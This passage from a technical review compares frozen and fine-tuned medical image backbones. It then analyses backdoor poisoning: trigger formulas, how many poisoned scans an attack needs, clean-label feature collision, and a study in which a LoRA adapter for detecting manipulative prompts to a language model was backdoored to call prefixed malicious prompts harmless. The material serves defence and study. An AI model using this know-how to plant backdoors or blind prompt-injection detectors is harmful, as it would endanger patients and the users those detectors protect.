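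RETFound, an eye model, was right 86.8% of the time when frozen and 77.1% when the researchers updated its last two blocks. Labelling every eye in this collection as diseased would have been right 67.4% of the time, so the update removed about half of RETFound's advantage over a constant answer. No other backbone in the study changed significantly. MedSigLIP, which was trained on many kinds of medical images, scored 94.4% frozen and 94.8% updated. EyeCLIP, another eye model, fell from 88.2% to 85.8%, and a general image model rose from 84.9% to 85.7%.

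RETFound did not always score higher when frozen. *VOLMO* (2026) compared frozen and updated versions on several eye conditions using F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. The frozen version scored higher on diabetic eye disease (84.9 to 78.7) and lower on macular degeneration (87.9 to 90.7), and the two were within a point of each other on glaucoma. Phuntsho and colleagues also cite an experiment on cross-sectional scans of the retina in which updating RETFound's top four blocks raised its AUROC from 0.987 to 0.997.

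The number of labels may explain part of the conflict. The ultra-widefield study used 13 times as many training images as Nouyed and colleagues did, and in that study the backbones with fill-in pretraining gained the most from updating. Training settings may also matter. After partial fine-tuning, RETFound did significantly worse than a general image model with no specialisation in eyes, possibly because the learning rate or another setting suited it badly. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so a ten-point loss is better treated as a risk with small datasets than as a typical result.

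### Another hospital

Freezing usually does better relative to updating when researchers test the model on data from another source. In *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models*, Enda, Oda and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish five types of brain tumour in microscope images of tissue. They had 254 cases from their own region and tested the models on 698 from EBRAINS, an outside collection. Their main pretrained model was UNI, which was pretrained on a very large number of tissue images.

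On local cases, the two versions of UNI performed about equally well, with an average recall of 0.88 when frozen and 0.87 after full fine-tuning. Both were less accurate on outside cases, but the frozen version was significantly better there, correctly identifying 479 of the 698 tumours with an average recall of 0.75.

Updating the model mainly reduced its accuracy on one type of tumour, astrocytomas with a mutation in the IDH gene. The frozen version recognised 59% of these and the updated version 34%. In one subgroup of 70, the updated version misclassified 24 as oligodendrogliomas, a different tumour with a different outlook. The updated version did slightly better on actual oligodendrogliomas, by 59% to 52%, but that difference could be chance. Average scores can hide a failure like this, so the hospital should compare the two versions on each type of tumour.

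Enda and colleagues also tested two weaker backbones, one pretrained on general photographs and the other an older tissue model. Updating made both more accurate on local image patches, but neither freezing nor updating was clearly better on the outside cases. UNI performed much better than both. With 10 training patches per case, frozen UNI had an average recall of 0.74 on the outside cases, while the fully updated weaker models reached 0.64 and 0.68 with 500 patches per case.

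Extra images from the same patients did little to improve the stronger backbones. Going from 10 to 500 patches per case raised frozen UNI's recall on local cases by 0.04 and lowered updated UNI's recall on outside cases by 0.01. Enda and colleagues suggest that strong backbones quickly learn patterns specific to the institution that supplies the training data, and that more patches then reinforce those patterns.

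Pai and colleagues found a similar advantage for freezing in a harder task, predicting whether lung cancer patients would survive for two years. They trained on 291 patients from one centre and tested on two outside groups of 420 and 133 patients. Frozen features gave the best predictions in both groups, but with AUROCs of only 0.64 and 0.65. In the smaller group, chance could explain their lead over nearly all the other models.

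Nouyed and colleagues report the main exception. They trained models on their 516 photographs and tested them on 1,600 from another collection. MedSigLIP scored 83.7% frozen and 80.2% updated. EyeCLIP scored 55.4% frozen and 72.8% updated, although the frozen version had been slightly ahead on the original photographs. Frozen EyeCLIP found only 21% of the diseased eyes in the new collection. Freezing the backbone doesn't guarantee a stable model, because training can still set the head's threshold at a value that suits only one camera or clinic.

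### From adults to children

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) give the most detailed comparison under a change of population. They trained eight models on 11,894 chest X-rays of adults to recognise five labels, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and "no finding", and tested them on X-rays of both adults and children. They used no images of children to adapt the models or to choose which version of each model to keep.

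Averaged over the eight models, AUROC on children was 60.72% with linear probing, 65.84% with partial fine-tuning and 69.00% with full fine-tuning. Updating did better than freezing on average, but the results for individual models were less uniform.

| Backbone | Pretraining data | Linear probing | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Medical images with text | 79.3% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
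| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 79.2% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| BiomedCLIP | Images and captions from scientific papers | 75.0% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| DINOv2 | General photographs | 57.2% | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | General photographs | 56.1% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| CLIP | General photographs with captions | 53.0% | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | General photographs | 46.8% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays with reports | 39.2% | 58.3% | 68.2% |

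Full fine-tuning did not improve the three backbones that did best when frozen. MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP each lost about three points, and RAD-DINO barely changed. The other five backbones account for the entire rise in the average. BioViL-T alone accounts for more than two fifths of it, because its frozen version ranked children's X-rays worse than chance.

A hospital that can choose its backbone should therefore look at the best result in each column instead of the mean. The best frozen model scored 79.3%, the best partially updated one 79.8% and the best fully updated one 78.8%. With a good backbone, freezing lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

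Finding a good backbone is the harder part. In this case, adult scores would have identified the three best frozen backbones for children, but they would have been misleading for comparing the rest. Frozen BioViL-T scored three points higher than frozen DenseNet-121 on adults and 17 points lower on children. Pretraining on chest X-rays didn't prevent this, as both BioViL-T and RAD-DINO had been pretrained on them.

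The results also depend on the measure used. Inácio and colleagues also report average precision, which is higher when the images a model scores highest have the finding. Full fine-tuning raised MedCLIP's average precision on adults from 64.0% to 70.3% but lowered it on children from 35.3% to 25.8%. By contrast, partial fine-tuning raised BiomedCLIP's average precision on children from 21.0% to 31.4%, even though its AUROC fell slightly.

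Some of these differences are uncertain. The children's dataset had few cases of certain findings, and results for several updated models varied by five points or more between repeated runs. The adult and child X-rays also come from different datasets, so the gap between their results isn't due to age alone.

### Classifying images and outlining structures

Frozen features are better for identifying what an image shows than for outlining where it appears. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight backbones on both kinds of task. Six were pretrained on medical images that included chest X-rays, and two on general images. The tasks were to recognise a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart, and to outline the collapsed area and the heart. For every task, the researchers used a linear head, first with the backbone frozen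 and then with the whole model updated.

In classification, medical backbones performed nearly as well frozen as updated. Frozen medical backbones detected collapsed lungs with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.96. Updating significantly improved only three of the eight backbones, one of them from 0.877 to 0.879. For enlarged hearts, the two general backbones gained the most from updating, rising from 0.842 to 0.872 and from 0.866 to 0.919. The strongest medical backbone fell from 0.945 to 0.937.

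Outlining a collapsed lung was much harder. The measure was the Dice coefficient, which is the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The frozen backbones scored between 0.22 and 0.43. Updating significantly improved seven of the eight, but the best score was still only 0.476.

The heart is large and has a clear edge, so the same frozen backbones outlined it well, with scores of 0.89 to 0.94. Updating the backbones raised the scores to between 0.91 and 0.96. Frozen features can therefore be good enough for outlining an obvious structure. The collapsed lung is often a thin dark strip at the edge of the chest, and a backbone that summarises an image in coarse patches may not record exactly where the strip ends.

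The good classification scores should also be read with some caution. About 74% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition, compared with 11% of the others. Li and colleagues found that the models used the tube as a shortcut. The tube helps a model detect a collapsed lung but not outline the collapsed area. Some of the apparent strength of frozen features in classification may come from clues like this, which would be missing in untreated patients.

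The researchers also trained a network called SegFormer from scratch. It scored 0.478 on collapsed lungs and matched the best updated backbone on hearts. For outlining tasks with a few thousand labelled images, a hospital may not need a pretrained backbone.

These gains came with the backbone's learning rate set to a thousandth of the head's. Such a low rate limits distortion, but a higher one might have widened the gap between frozen and updated models on the difficult outlines.

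### LoRA and other small updates

LoRA and similar methods often match full fine-tuning while training far fewer parameters. Phuntsho and colleagues cite a method that graded diabetic eye disease with 76.4% accuracy, against 75.6% for full fine-tuning, by training fewer than 500,000 parameters around a frozen CLIP backbone. In the CT experiment mentioned earlier, LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty, so training fewer parameters is not always an advantage when data is scarce.

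There is less evidence about accuracy at new sites. Enda and colleagues cite a study of tissue-image backbones in which linear probing and full fine-tuning performed about equally well on familiar data, and LoRA did better than either on unfamiliar data. This would make LoRA an attractive compromise, since it can correct the features without changing them much. The finding also fits the earlier results on texture photographs.

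Larger gains in the literature often come from comparisons that don't isolate the method. Med-SA, which trains about 2% of the parameters of a general outlining model, raised the model's overlap score on abdominal organs from 54.8% to 88.3%. The lower score is for the unadapted model, and Med-SA combines several changes, so the result doesn't show how LoRA-type training compares with full fine-tuning. Only 68 of the 705 studies reviewed by Phuntsho and colleagues reported how many parameters they trained.

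### Conditions that recur

The earlier comparisons outside medical images also gave mixed results. Full fine-tuning helped every backbone on texture photographs but harmed some on brain recordings. Satellite images, legal documents and program code differ from all of these in their data and available models, so users in those fields can apply the conditions below but can't assume the same percentages.

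Updating tends to improve accuracy when the backbone was pretrained on a different kind of data, thousands of reliable labels are available, and the model will be used on data similar to its fine-tuning data. It also helps when the output must follow fine or faint boundaries. With only a few hundred labels, or a backbone that already separates the classes well, freezing often does as well or better. Moving to a new site favours freezing only if the frozen features still work well there, which was true of UNI but not EyeCLIP.

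In several of these studies, replacing a weak backbone with a strong one improved results more than updating the backbone instead of freezing it. A hospital that is reluctant to update its backbone should therefore try several trusted ones before it accepts a large loss of accuracy.

The researchers presumed that the data in all these experiments was clean, although its labels were imperfect. For example, a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray, and software drew the reference outlines of the heart. Nobody planted poisoned samples or tested the finished models for backdoor triggers. A backdoor usually leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, so the same comparisons on poisoned data could have produced nearly identical scores.

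## How a trigger is learned when the backbone is frozen

Freezing a clean backbone stops poisoned scans from changing how it computes features, but the head can still learn a backdoor. A white square in the corner of a scan usually changes that scan's features a little. If the change is similar on every scan, the head can learn to treat it as evidence for the label "normal".

### When a trigger flips the answer

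For a scan x that shows pneumonia, let the clean margin m be the linear head's weighted sum for "pneumonia" minus its weighted sum for "normal". The trigger moves the features by a distance s in a direction d, from g(x) to g(x) + sd. If w_P and w_N are the head's weights for "pneumonia" and "normal", the margin becomes

$$m - s\,a, \qquad a = (w_N - w_P)^\top d$$

Here a is the head's weight difference along the shift, meaning how strongly it counts movement in that direction as evidence for "normal". The answer flips when sa is greater than m, or

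$$a > \frac{m}{s}$$

If the clean margin is 2.0 and the square shifts the features by 0.5, the weight difference must exceed 4 to change the answer. A difference of 3 lowers the margin to 0.5, which leaves the answer as "pneumonia", while a difference of 5 lowers it to −0.5 and changes the answer to "normal". With more than two classes, the attacker's class must score higher than all the others.

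For a given trigger, freezing the backbone fixes the size of the feature shift, s, but training still determines the head's response to that shift, a. Only a trigger that leaves the features unchanged is certain to fail.

### What raises the weight difference

Clean scans contain no white squares. If their features hardly vary in direction d, clean scans have little influence on a, so the poisoned scans can determine it almost entirely.

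A simplified calculation shows how many poisoned scans this takes. Suppose N poisoned scans all have clean margin m and the same shift, and the clean scans do not vary in that direction at all. The hospital trains the head with the usual logistic loss plus a regularisation penalty, λa²/2, which discourages large weights. Each poisoned scan pulls a upwards, but less strongly once the head confidently calls the scan "normal". The penalty pulls a back towards zero. The two balance when

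$$\lambda a = \frac{N s}{1 + e^{\,sa - m}}$$

At the tipping point sa equals m, which gives N = 2λm/s². The table uses a margin of 2.0.

| Shift | Weight difference needed | Poisoned scans needed, λ = 1 | Poisoned scans needed, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 64 | 640 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 400 | 4,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of poisoned scans the attacker needs. With a shift of 0.5 and λ = 1, the 100 poisoned scans from the dishonest clinic would raise the weight difference to about 7.5, enough to flip the prediction for scans with clean margins of up to about 3.7.

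In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) show the same rule with a more complete analysis. When a linear model's features are fixed, its response to the trigger depends on the poisoned share multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the data therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. If the model can also learn a feature for the trigger, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong.

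The experiment used simulated data with the statistics of handwritten 3s and 8s. With 1% of one class poisoned and a weak trigger, the linear model gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time, no more than its ordinary error rate, while the model with a learned feature did so 97% of the time. Making the trigger five times as strong raised the linear model's rate to 59%, and also increasing the poison to 5% raised it to 99%. Fixed features made the attack harder, but it still succeeded with enough poison and a strong trigger.

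A frozen pretrained backbone may give less protection than the theory predicts. In the theory, a frozen feature doesn't respond to the trigger because it points in a random direction. Pretrained features aren't random, and some may already respond to squares, edges or printed marks. By Seddik and Seddik's formula, at 1% poison a frozen feature gives the attacker the more favourable rate if roughly a third of the trigger lies along that feature's direction.

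The table overstates how well regularisation defends against the trigger, because it holds the clean margin at 2.0. In practice the penalty shrinks the other weights too, which lowers the margin. If every weight halved, the margin and the trigger's effect would both halve, and no answer would change. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) found that the penalty reduces the weight along the trigger, but that the share of poison matters far more. In a realistic setting, with about 1% poison, stronger regularisation tended to make the attack more successful, so the hospital shouldn't rely on it for protection.

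### How few poisoned samples can be enough

In principle, one poisoned sample can be enough to teach a classifier a trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a regularised linear classifier. The easiest case is a direction in which clean data are always zero, such as a pixel that is always black. If the poisoned sample extends far enough in that direction, the classifier must give the direction some weight to fit the sample. The attacker can then change the classifier's answers on other inputs by adding a larger amount of the same pattern. The poison doesn't change the classifier's answers on clean data, so no test of clean accuracy could reveal it.

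If clean data do use the direction, the poisoned sample may have to be enormous, and the size that guarantees the attack will succeed grows with the size of the dataset. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether anyone would notice such a sample. Still, the proof means that having only a few poisoned samples does not guarantee safety.

A frozen backbone makes this attack harder, because the attacker can choose an image but can't set its features directly. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) suggests how much harder, though it tested attacks meant to lower accuracy in general, not to plant a trigger. With CLIP, a backbone trained on captioned images, altering the features directly cut accuracy, which started at 92.3%, by up to 44.5 points. An attack that had to produce actual images with harmful features cut it by only 7 points.

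### Why the shift must be consistent

The calculation also assumed that the trigger shifts every scan's features in the same direction. If it shifted half the poisoned scans by 0.5 in direction d and the other half by 0.5 in the opposite direction, their effects on a would cancel out, and a linear head could not learn the trigger from that direction. A nonlinear head could still learn it by responding to the size of the shift and ignoring its sign.

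A white square on the black corner of a handwritten digit changes the input in the same way in every image, at least for a classifier that works directly on pixels. This helps explain why the linear classifiers that Khan and Abusaqer trained on digits learned the trigger so easily.

### Measured attacks on a frozen backbone

A patch affects pretrained features less predictably than pixels, because it can shift the features of two images differently. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a head can still learn the trigger. They trained only a head on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a clean backbone pretrained on the image collection STL-10. The target class contained 1,250 poisoned images, which made up 20% of the class. The attacker knew nothing about the backbone, and the researchers applied no defence.

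| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 85.04% | 92.21% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 84.84% | 89.12% |

At this accuracy, ordinary mistakes would put fewer than 2% of images in any one wrong class, so the trigger must account for nearly all of the attacker's success. The result shows that a clean frozen backbone is not enough to prevent a backdoor. However, the head had three layers, which made it more flexible than a linear probe, so a linear probe on the same features might have resisted the attack somewhat better.

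Zhang and colleagues also tried seven attacks on a traffic-sign dataset, using a frozen backbone pretrained on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of the attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | The same patch on every poisoned image | 95.0% |
| Blended | The same faint pattern over every image | 90.4% |
| SIG | A faint repeating pattern, with every label correct | 74.4% |
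| Adap-Patch | Patches that vary between images | 28.2% |
| WaNet | A slight warping that varies between images | 8.8% |

The researchers attribute the weak results to triggers that differ from one poisoned sample to the next, which fits the derivation. WaNet's warping may also be so slight that it barely shifts the features. But attacks with varying triggers can still succeed. Adap-Blend, whose pattern also varies, succeeded on 69.7% of the same signs. Adap-Patch itself reached 71.8% on photographs of house numbers, in a test where a different attacker had also tampered with the backbone.

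### Poisoned samples with correct labels

A radiologist who checked the clinics' scans might spot pneumonia labelled as "normal". Some attacks avoid this risk by leaving every label correct and relying instead on the attacker's knowledge of the backbone.

One of these methods is feature collision. Suppose an attacker wants the software to miss pneumonia in one patient's scan. The attacker takes a healthy person's scan and alters it slightly, so that it still looks healthy but the backbone gives it almost the same features as the patient's scan. The radiologist correctly labels the altered scan "normal". The head then learns to label those features "normal", so it labels the patient's scan "normal" too. This attack uses no trigger and affects only the chosen scan.

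Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). They froze InceptionV3, a public backbone, and trained a new final layer to distinguish dogs from fish. In each of 1,099 trials, they added a single poisoned image to the training data, aimed at a different test image each time, and every trial succeeded. Average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%. The poisoned image rotated the final layer's boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average.

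The perfect score depended partly on the small dataset. The head had 2,048 weights but only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one. A hospital training a head on 768 features with a few hundred scans would be in the same position. Freezing is most likely to help accuracy when labels are this scarce, but the head can then memorise any single bad scan.

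Freezing also helped the attacker by keeping the poisoned image's features exactly where the attacker had put them. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a different network on other images, their attack used about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Training could change the network so that a poisoned image's features moved back among those of other images in its own class.

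### When the attacker knows the backbone

An attack that relies on matching features may fail on a different backbone. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images with nearly identical features in one backbone can have very different features in another.

To measure the effect, Schwarzschild and colleagues froze a backbone pretrained on one collection of images and trained a linear head on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, of which 25 were poisoned. All labels were correct, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. They tested one case where the attacker had an exact copy of the frozen backbone and another where the user's backbone had a different design from the attacker's. They repeated the test on TinyImageNet, a larger collection, with 250 poisoned images.

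| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

Bullseye Polytope, the strongest attack, surrounds the chosen image's features with those of several poisoned images. It was about ten times as successful when the attacker knew the backbone. Like feature collision and Convex Polytope, it has no trigger and targets a single image.

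The last two attacks do use triggers, and they did badly even when the attacker knew the backbone. With 100 trials per test, the difference between 10.0% and 9.5% could easily be chance, so these figures don't show that a secret backbone protects against triggers. Zhang and colleagues' patch succeeded 92% of the time without the attacker knowing the backbone, because mislabelled images with the same visible mark don't need to match any particular features. Their correctly labelled SIG attack also worked well without this knowledge, but it used hundreds of poisoned images and a stronger pattern. Knowing the backbone matters most to an attacker who can add only a few, barely altered images.

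Schwarzschild and colleagues also poisoned networks that they trained from scratch. Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 44% on TinyImageNet, which might suggest that updating every layer is safer than freezing. But the two sets of results aren't a matched comparison:

- The networks started from random weights, so nobody fine-tuned a trusted backbone.
- On CIFAR-10, the researchers used 500 poisoned images in the full training set instead of 25 in 2,500, and trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 40.
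- The CIFAR-10 result is an average over three network designs, and the attacker had access to only one of them.

A fair test would start from the same pretrained backbone, use the same poisoned data and change only which layers the user trains.

### Current medical backbones

These benchmarks used small images and older networks. Khan and colleagues ran the closest recent test on medical backbones, using four CLIP-type models and six collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. A CLIP-type model classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia", so the text features serve as the head's weights. In prompt learning, the user freezes the whole model and trains only a few numbers placed before each class name.

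Even this small adjustment can introduce a backdoor. Khan and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind, BAPLe, used noise too faint to see as its trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time on several medical models, which stayed accurate on clean inputs. When they moved the poisoned prompts and the noise to a different medical model, the backdoor sometimes kept working, depending on the dataset and the original model. Using a different backbone from the attacker's therefore does not always prevent the attack.

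But BAPLe's attacker has more power than a dishonest clinic, because it trains the prompt and adjusts the trigger at the same time, as a company that adapts models for hospitals could. The clinics in the example only supply scans, and the hospital trains the head itself. The literature appears to have no comparable tests of that situation with a linear probe on DINOv2 or another recent general backbone.

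### When freezing does limit a trigger

Freezing gives the most protection when the trigger doesn't affect the backbone's features. Some triggers may disappear before they reach the backbone, for example if the hospital shrinks its scans and a faint pattern averages out. The hospital can test a pattern's effect before training, because a frozen backbone's response to it won't change later. It could add a white square to a few hundred of its own scans and measure how far the features move, and whether they move in the same direction for every scan. This test only covers patterns the hospital thinks of trying.

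A medical backbone may well encode a small square in the corner of an image, because its features can capture details that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Filiot and colleagues' tissue backbone, for example, grouped images by medical centre, which has nothing to do with cancer.

A simple head also helps, mainly against triggers that vary from image to image, though even the simplest head can learn a fixed, visible patch. A linear head has only one weight difference for each direction, while a large nonlinear head can learn several unrelated patterns that lead to the same answer. The head with 87 million parameters in Palés Huix and colleagues' experiments could probably learn almost any trigger that appears in its input features, so freezing the backbone offers little security to a hospital that uses such a head.

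Finally, freezing is safer if the attacker doesn't know which backbone the hospital uses, but the backbones that are easiest to trust tend to be easy to guess. A famous public backbone is easier to vet and has many users who might notice a fault, but an attacker can also download it and test poisoned scans on it before sending them. Because the hospital leaves the backbone unchanged, the attacker's copy produces the same features. An obscure backbone is harder to guess, but fewer people have examined it.

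The hospital can partly avoid this dilemma by vetting several public backbones and choosing one at random after the scans arrive. If it has five candidates and the attacker prepares for only one, the attack would work about 24% of the time instead of 85%, based on Bullseye Polytope's success rates on CIFAR-10. The real benefit could be smaller, because an attacker can design poisoned images against several backbones at once, as in the Convex Polytope attack.

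Keeping the backbone secret does not protect against pneumonia scans with a white square and the label "normal", which are the easiest poisoned samples to make. A radiologist who rereads the outside scans could catch those wrong labels but would miss a feature collision. The hospital therefore has reason both to check the labels and to keep its choice of backbone private.

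## How a trigger is learned when the backbone is updated

With a frozen backbone, an attacker can only use the effect the trigger already has on the features. Updating the backbone lets training strengthen a weak effect, so the model can learn a new feature for the trigger.

### Building a feature for the trigger

In the earlier calculation, the answer flipped when the feature shift s times the head's weight difference a exceeded the clean margin m. A frozen backbone fixes the shift, so with a shift of 0.1 and a margin of 2.0, the weight difference has to exceed 20. If training can also change the shift, a shift and a weight difference of just over 1.4 each are enough.

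Each number also speeds up the growth of the other. A training step on a poisoned scan increases them in proportion to

$$\Delta a \propto \frac{s}{1+e^{\,sa-m}}, \qquad \Delta s \propto \frac{a}{1+e^{\,sa-m}}$$

A larger shift makes the head learn faster, and a larger weight difference makes the shift grow faster.

To see how many poisoned scans this takes, keep the assumptions of the frozen case, including its penalty on large weights, and add a penalty of λ(s − s₀)²/2 for moving the shift away from its pretrained value, s₀. If training settles exactly at the tipping point, the number of poisoned scans is

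$$N = 2\lambda k, \qquad \text{where } \frac{k}{(1-k^2)^2} = \frac{m}{s_0^2} \text{ and } 0<k<1$$

The table compares this with the frozen case, for a margin of 2.0 and λ = 10.

| Shift before training | Poisoned scans needed, frozen backbone | Poisoned scans needed, updated backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 640 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 19 |

With an updated backbone, 2λ poisoned scans (20 in this example) are always enough, however faint the trigger's original effect.

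This calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that the backbone can change its response to the trigger without disturbing its response to clean scans, and that training continues until the model stops changing. A faint trigger starts with a small s, so its feature grows slowly at first, and a short training run may end before the feature is large enough to matter. Seddik and Seddik's fuller analysis, described earlier, gives a similar but less pronounced result.

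Updating could also help an attacker whose trigger varies from image to image. The slight warping that did badly against Zhang and colleagues' frozen backbone has no consistent effect on fixed features, but an updated backbone might learn to detect warping itself. Feature collision is an exception because it relies on the poisoned image keeping the features the attacker gave it.

### Limiting what the model can learn

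If a trigger's feature grows slowly, a user might be able to stop training before it forms. In 2022, Zhu, Qin and colleagues tested this idea on the language model RoBERTa in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on poisoned text, the model learned the genuine task first and the trigger later. They called the early stage moderate fitting and tried to keep the model there by reducing its capacity, the number of passes through the data (epochs) or the learning rate.

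One way to reduce capacity is to generate all the trainable numbers from one short list, called the bottleneck. In one experiment, the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, and the triggers were meaningless words. Shortening the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

Ordinary LoRA did not protect the model well. Zhu and colleagues argue that LoRA limits the rank of the update to each weight matrix separately, so all the updates together can still hold a lot of information.

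Stronger triggers were also harder to stop. The table shows the results on film reviews when the trigger was a whole added sentence.

| What they reduced | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, from 32 to 1 | 94.56% to 92.81% | 100% to 42.21% |
| Epochs, from 15 to 1 | 94.62% to 90.77% | 100% to 35.20% |
| Learning rate, from 0.00002 to 0.0000005 | 94.78% to 91.60% | 100% to 60.75% |

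Each control lowered accuracy by two to four points, and the attack still succeeded at least a third of the time. The researchers also tried shorter training and a lower learning rate on an image model pretrained on general photographs. Using both together gave some protection against a patch but somewhat reduced accuracy. Neither helped against a faint pattern blended into the whole image.

These controls can also suppress rare patterns that are genuine. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items from a different task, none of them poisoned. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 92.20% on the reviews and from 95.42% to 71.21% on the news items. Accuracy on a rare disease with a few hundred scans could fall in the same way. If the hospital limits capacity as a security measure, it should check accuracy on its rarest conditions separately.

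### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same poison

LoRA's rank is the capacity limit that most users set. In LoRA's correction, BA, the matrix A reduces a layer's input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and the matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. A starts at small random values and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, analysed how this structure affects poisoning. They used a kernel, a function that measures how strongly a training step on one input x changes the model's output for another input x′. If h(x) is what reaches the layer when the model processes x, the layer's own contribution to the kernel is

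$$\text{full fine-tuning: } h(x)^\top h(x') \qquad\qquad \text{LoRA: } h(x)^\top A^\top A\, h(x')$$

Full fine-tuning can use every direction in which two inputs differ, while LoRA can use only the directions that its matrix A keeps. In a layer 768 numbers wide, rank-four LoRA keeps only four directions and, with the usual starting values, shrinks their contribution to about a third. If a trigger changes the layer's input only in directions that A discards, LoRA's correction is the same for the triggered input as for the clean one.

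The comparison assumes that the network is extremely wide, the rank doesn't exceed the layer's width n, and the variance of A's starting values is below 1/n. Standard software sets the variance to a third of that limit. Under these assumptions, LoRA's kernel is never larger than that of full fine-tuning. If A has full rank and a starting variance of exactly 1/n, the two kernels match on average.

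Liang and colleagues infer that LoRA should resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning but cope worse with untargeted poisoning. To learn a backdoor, the model must treat a clean input and its triggered copy differently, which is harder because LoRA limits the update to fewer directions. The same limit makes randomly wrong labels more harmful, because they do most damage when the model can't separate the mislabelled examples from the correct ones.

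The link from the kernel to attack success is an intuition that the theory does not prove. The theory also assumes that the kernel stays constant during training. It therefore does not cover how an updated backbone learns a trigger in the first calculation, where building a new feature changes the kernel.

Their experiments mostly agree with the prediction. They fine-tuned BERT-large, another language model, on six text-classification tasks, using LoRA at rank eight and a short string of punctuation as the trigger. LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on triggered text in two of the tasks and about equally well in another. When the researchers flipped labels at random instead, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the share of wrong labels. Raising the rank made LoRA more robust to wrong labels and less robust to the trigger.

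They also tried four other backdoor attacks. The table gives accuracy on triggered text, so higher numbers mean better resistance.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| A particular writing style | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Poisoned samples with correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| A poisoned instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |

LoRA's advantage was large for only two of the attacks. Under the poisoned instruction, both models did little better than guessing.

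The advantage was also small on Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model, where the attacker's aim was to make the model answer requests it should refuse. With 2% of the training data poisoned, LoRA lowered the success rates of three attacks from 90.91% to 84.85%, from 92.93% to 88.89%, and from 86.87% to 84.85%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts. If that was the test size, the differences are only six, four and two answers and could be due to chance. Even if the differences are real, LoRA would give a hospital little protection, because all three attacks still succeeded about 85% of the time or more.

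In the BERT experiments, low-rank LoRA used ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The researchers chose the rates to make both methods perform well, but the difference means the results don't isolate the effect of the low-rank structure. High-rank LoRA used the same rate as full fine-tuning, so the comparison between ranks has the same problem.

### A poisoned LoRA adapter

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that LoRA can give little protection. An adapter is the small file of LoRA corrections that users download and add to a pretrained model. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to flag prompts that try to manipulate an AI system.

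The clean training set had 546 examples. To poison it, Lelle copied some of the malicious prompts, put a reference to a technical standard in front of each copy, and labelled them harmless. The rows for 15, 20 and 24 poisoned examples are averages of three runs.

| Poisoned examples added | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 94.5% | 31.1% |
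| 20 | 96.3% | 72.8% |
| 24 | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| 25 | 95.7% | 100% |

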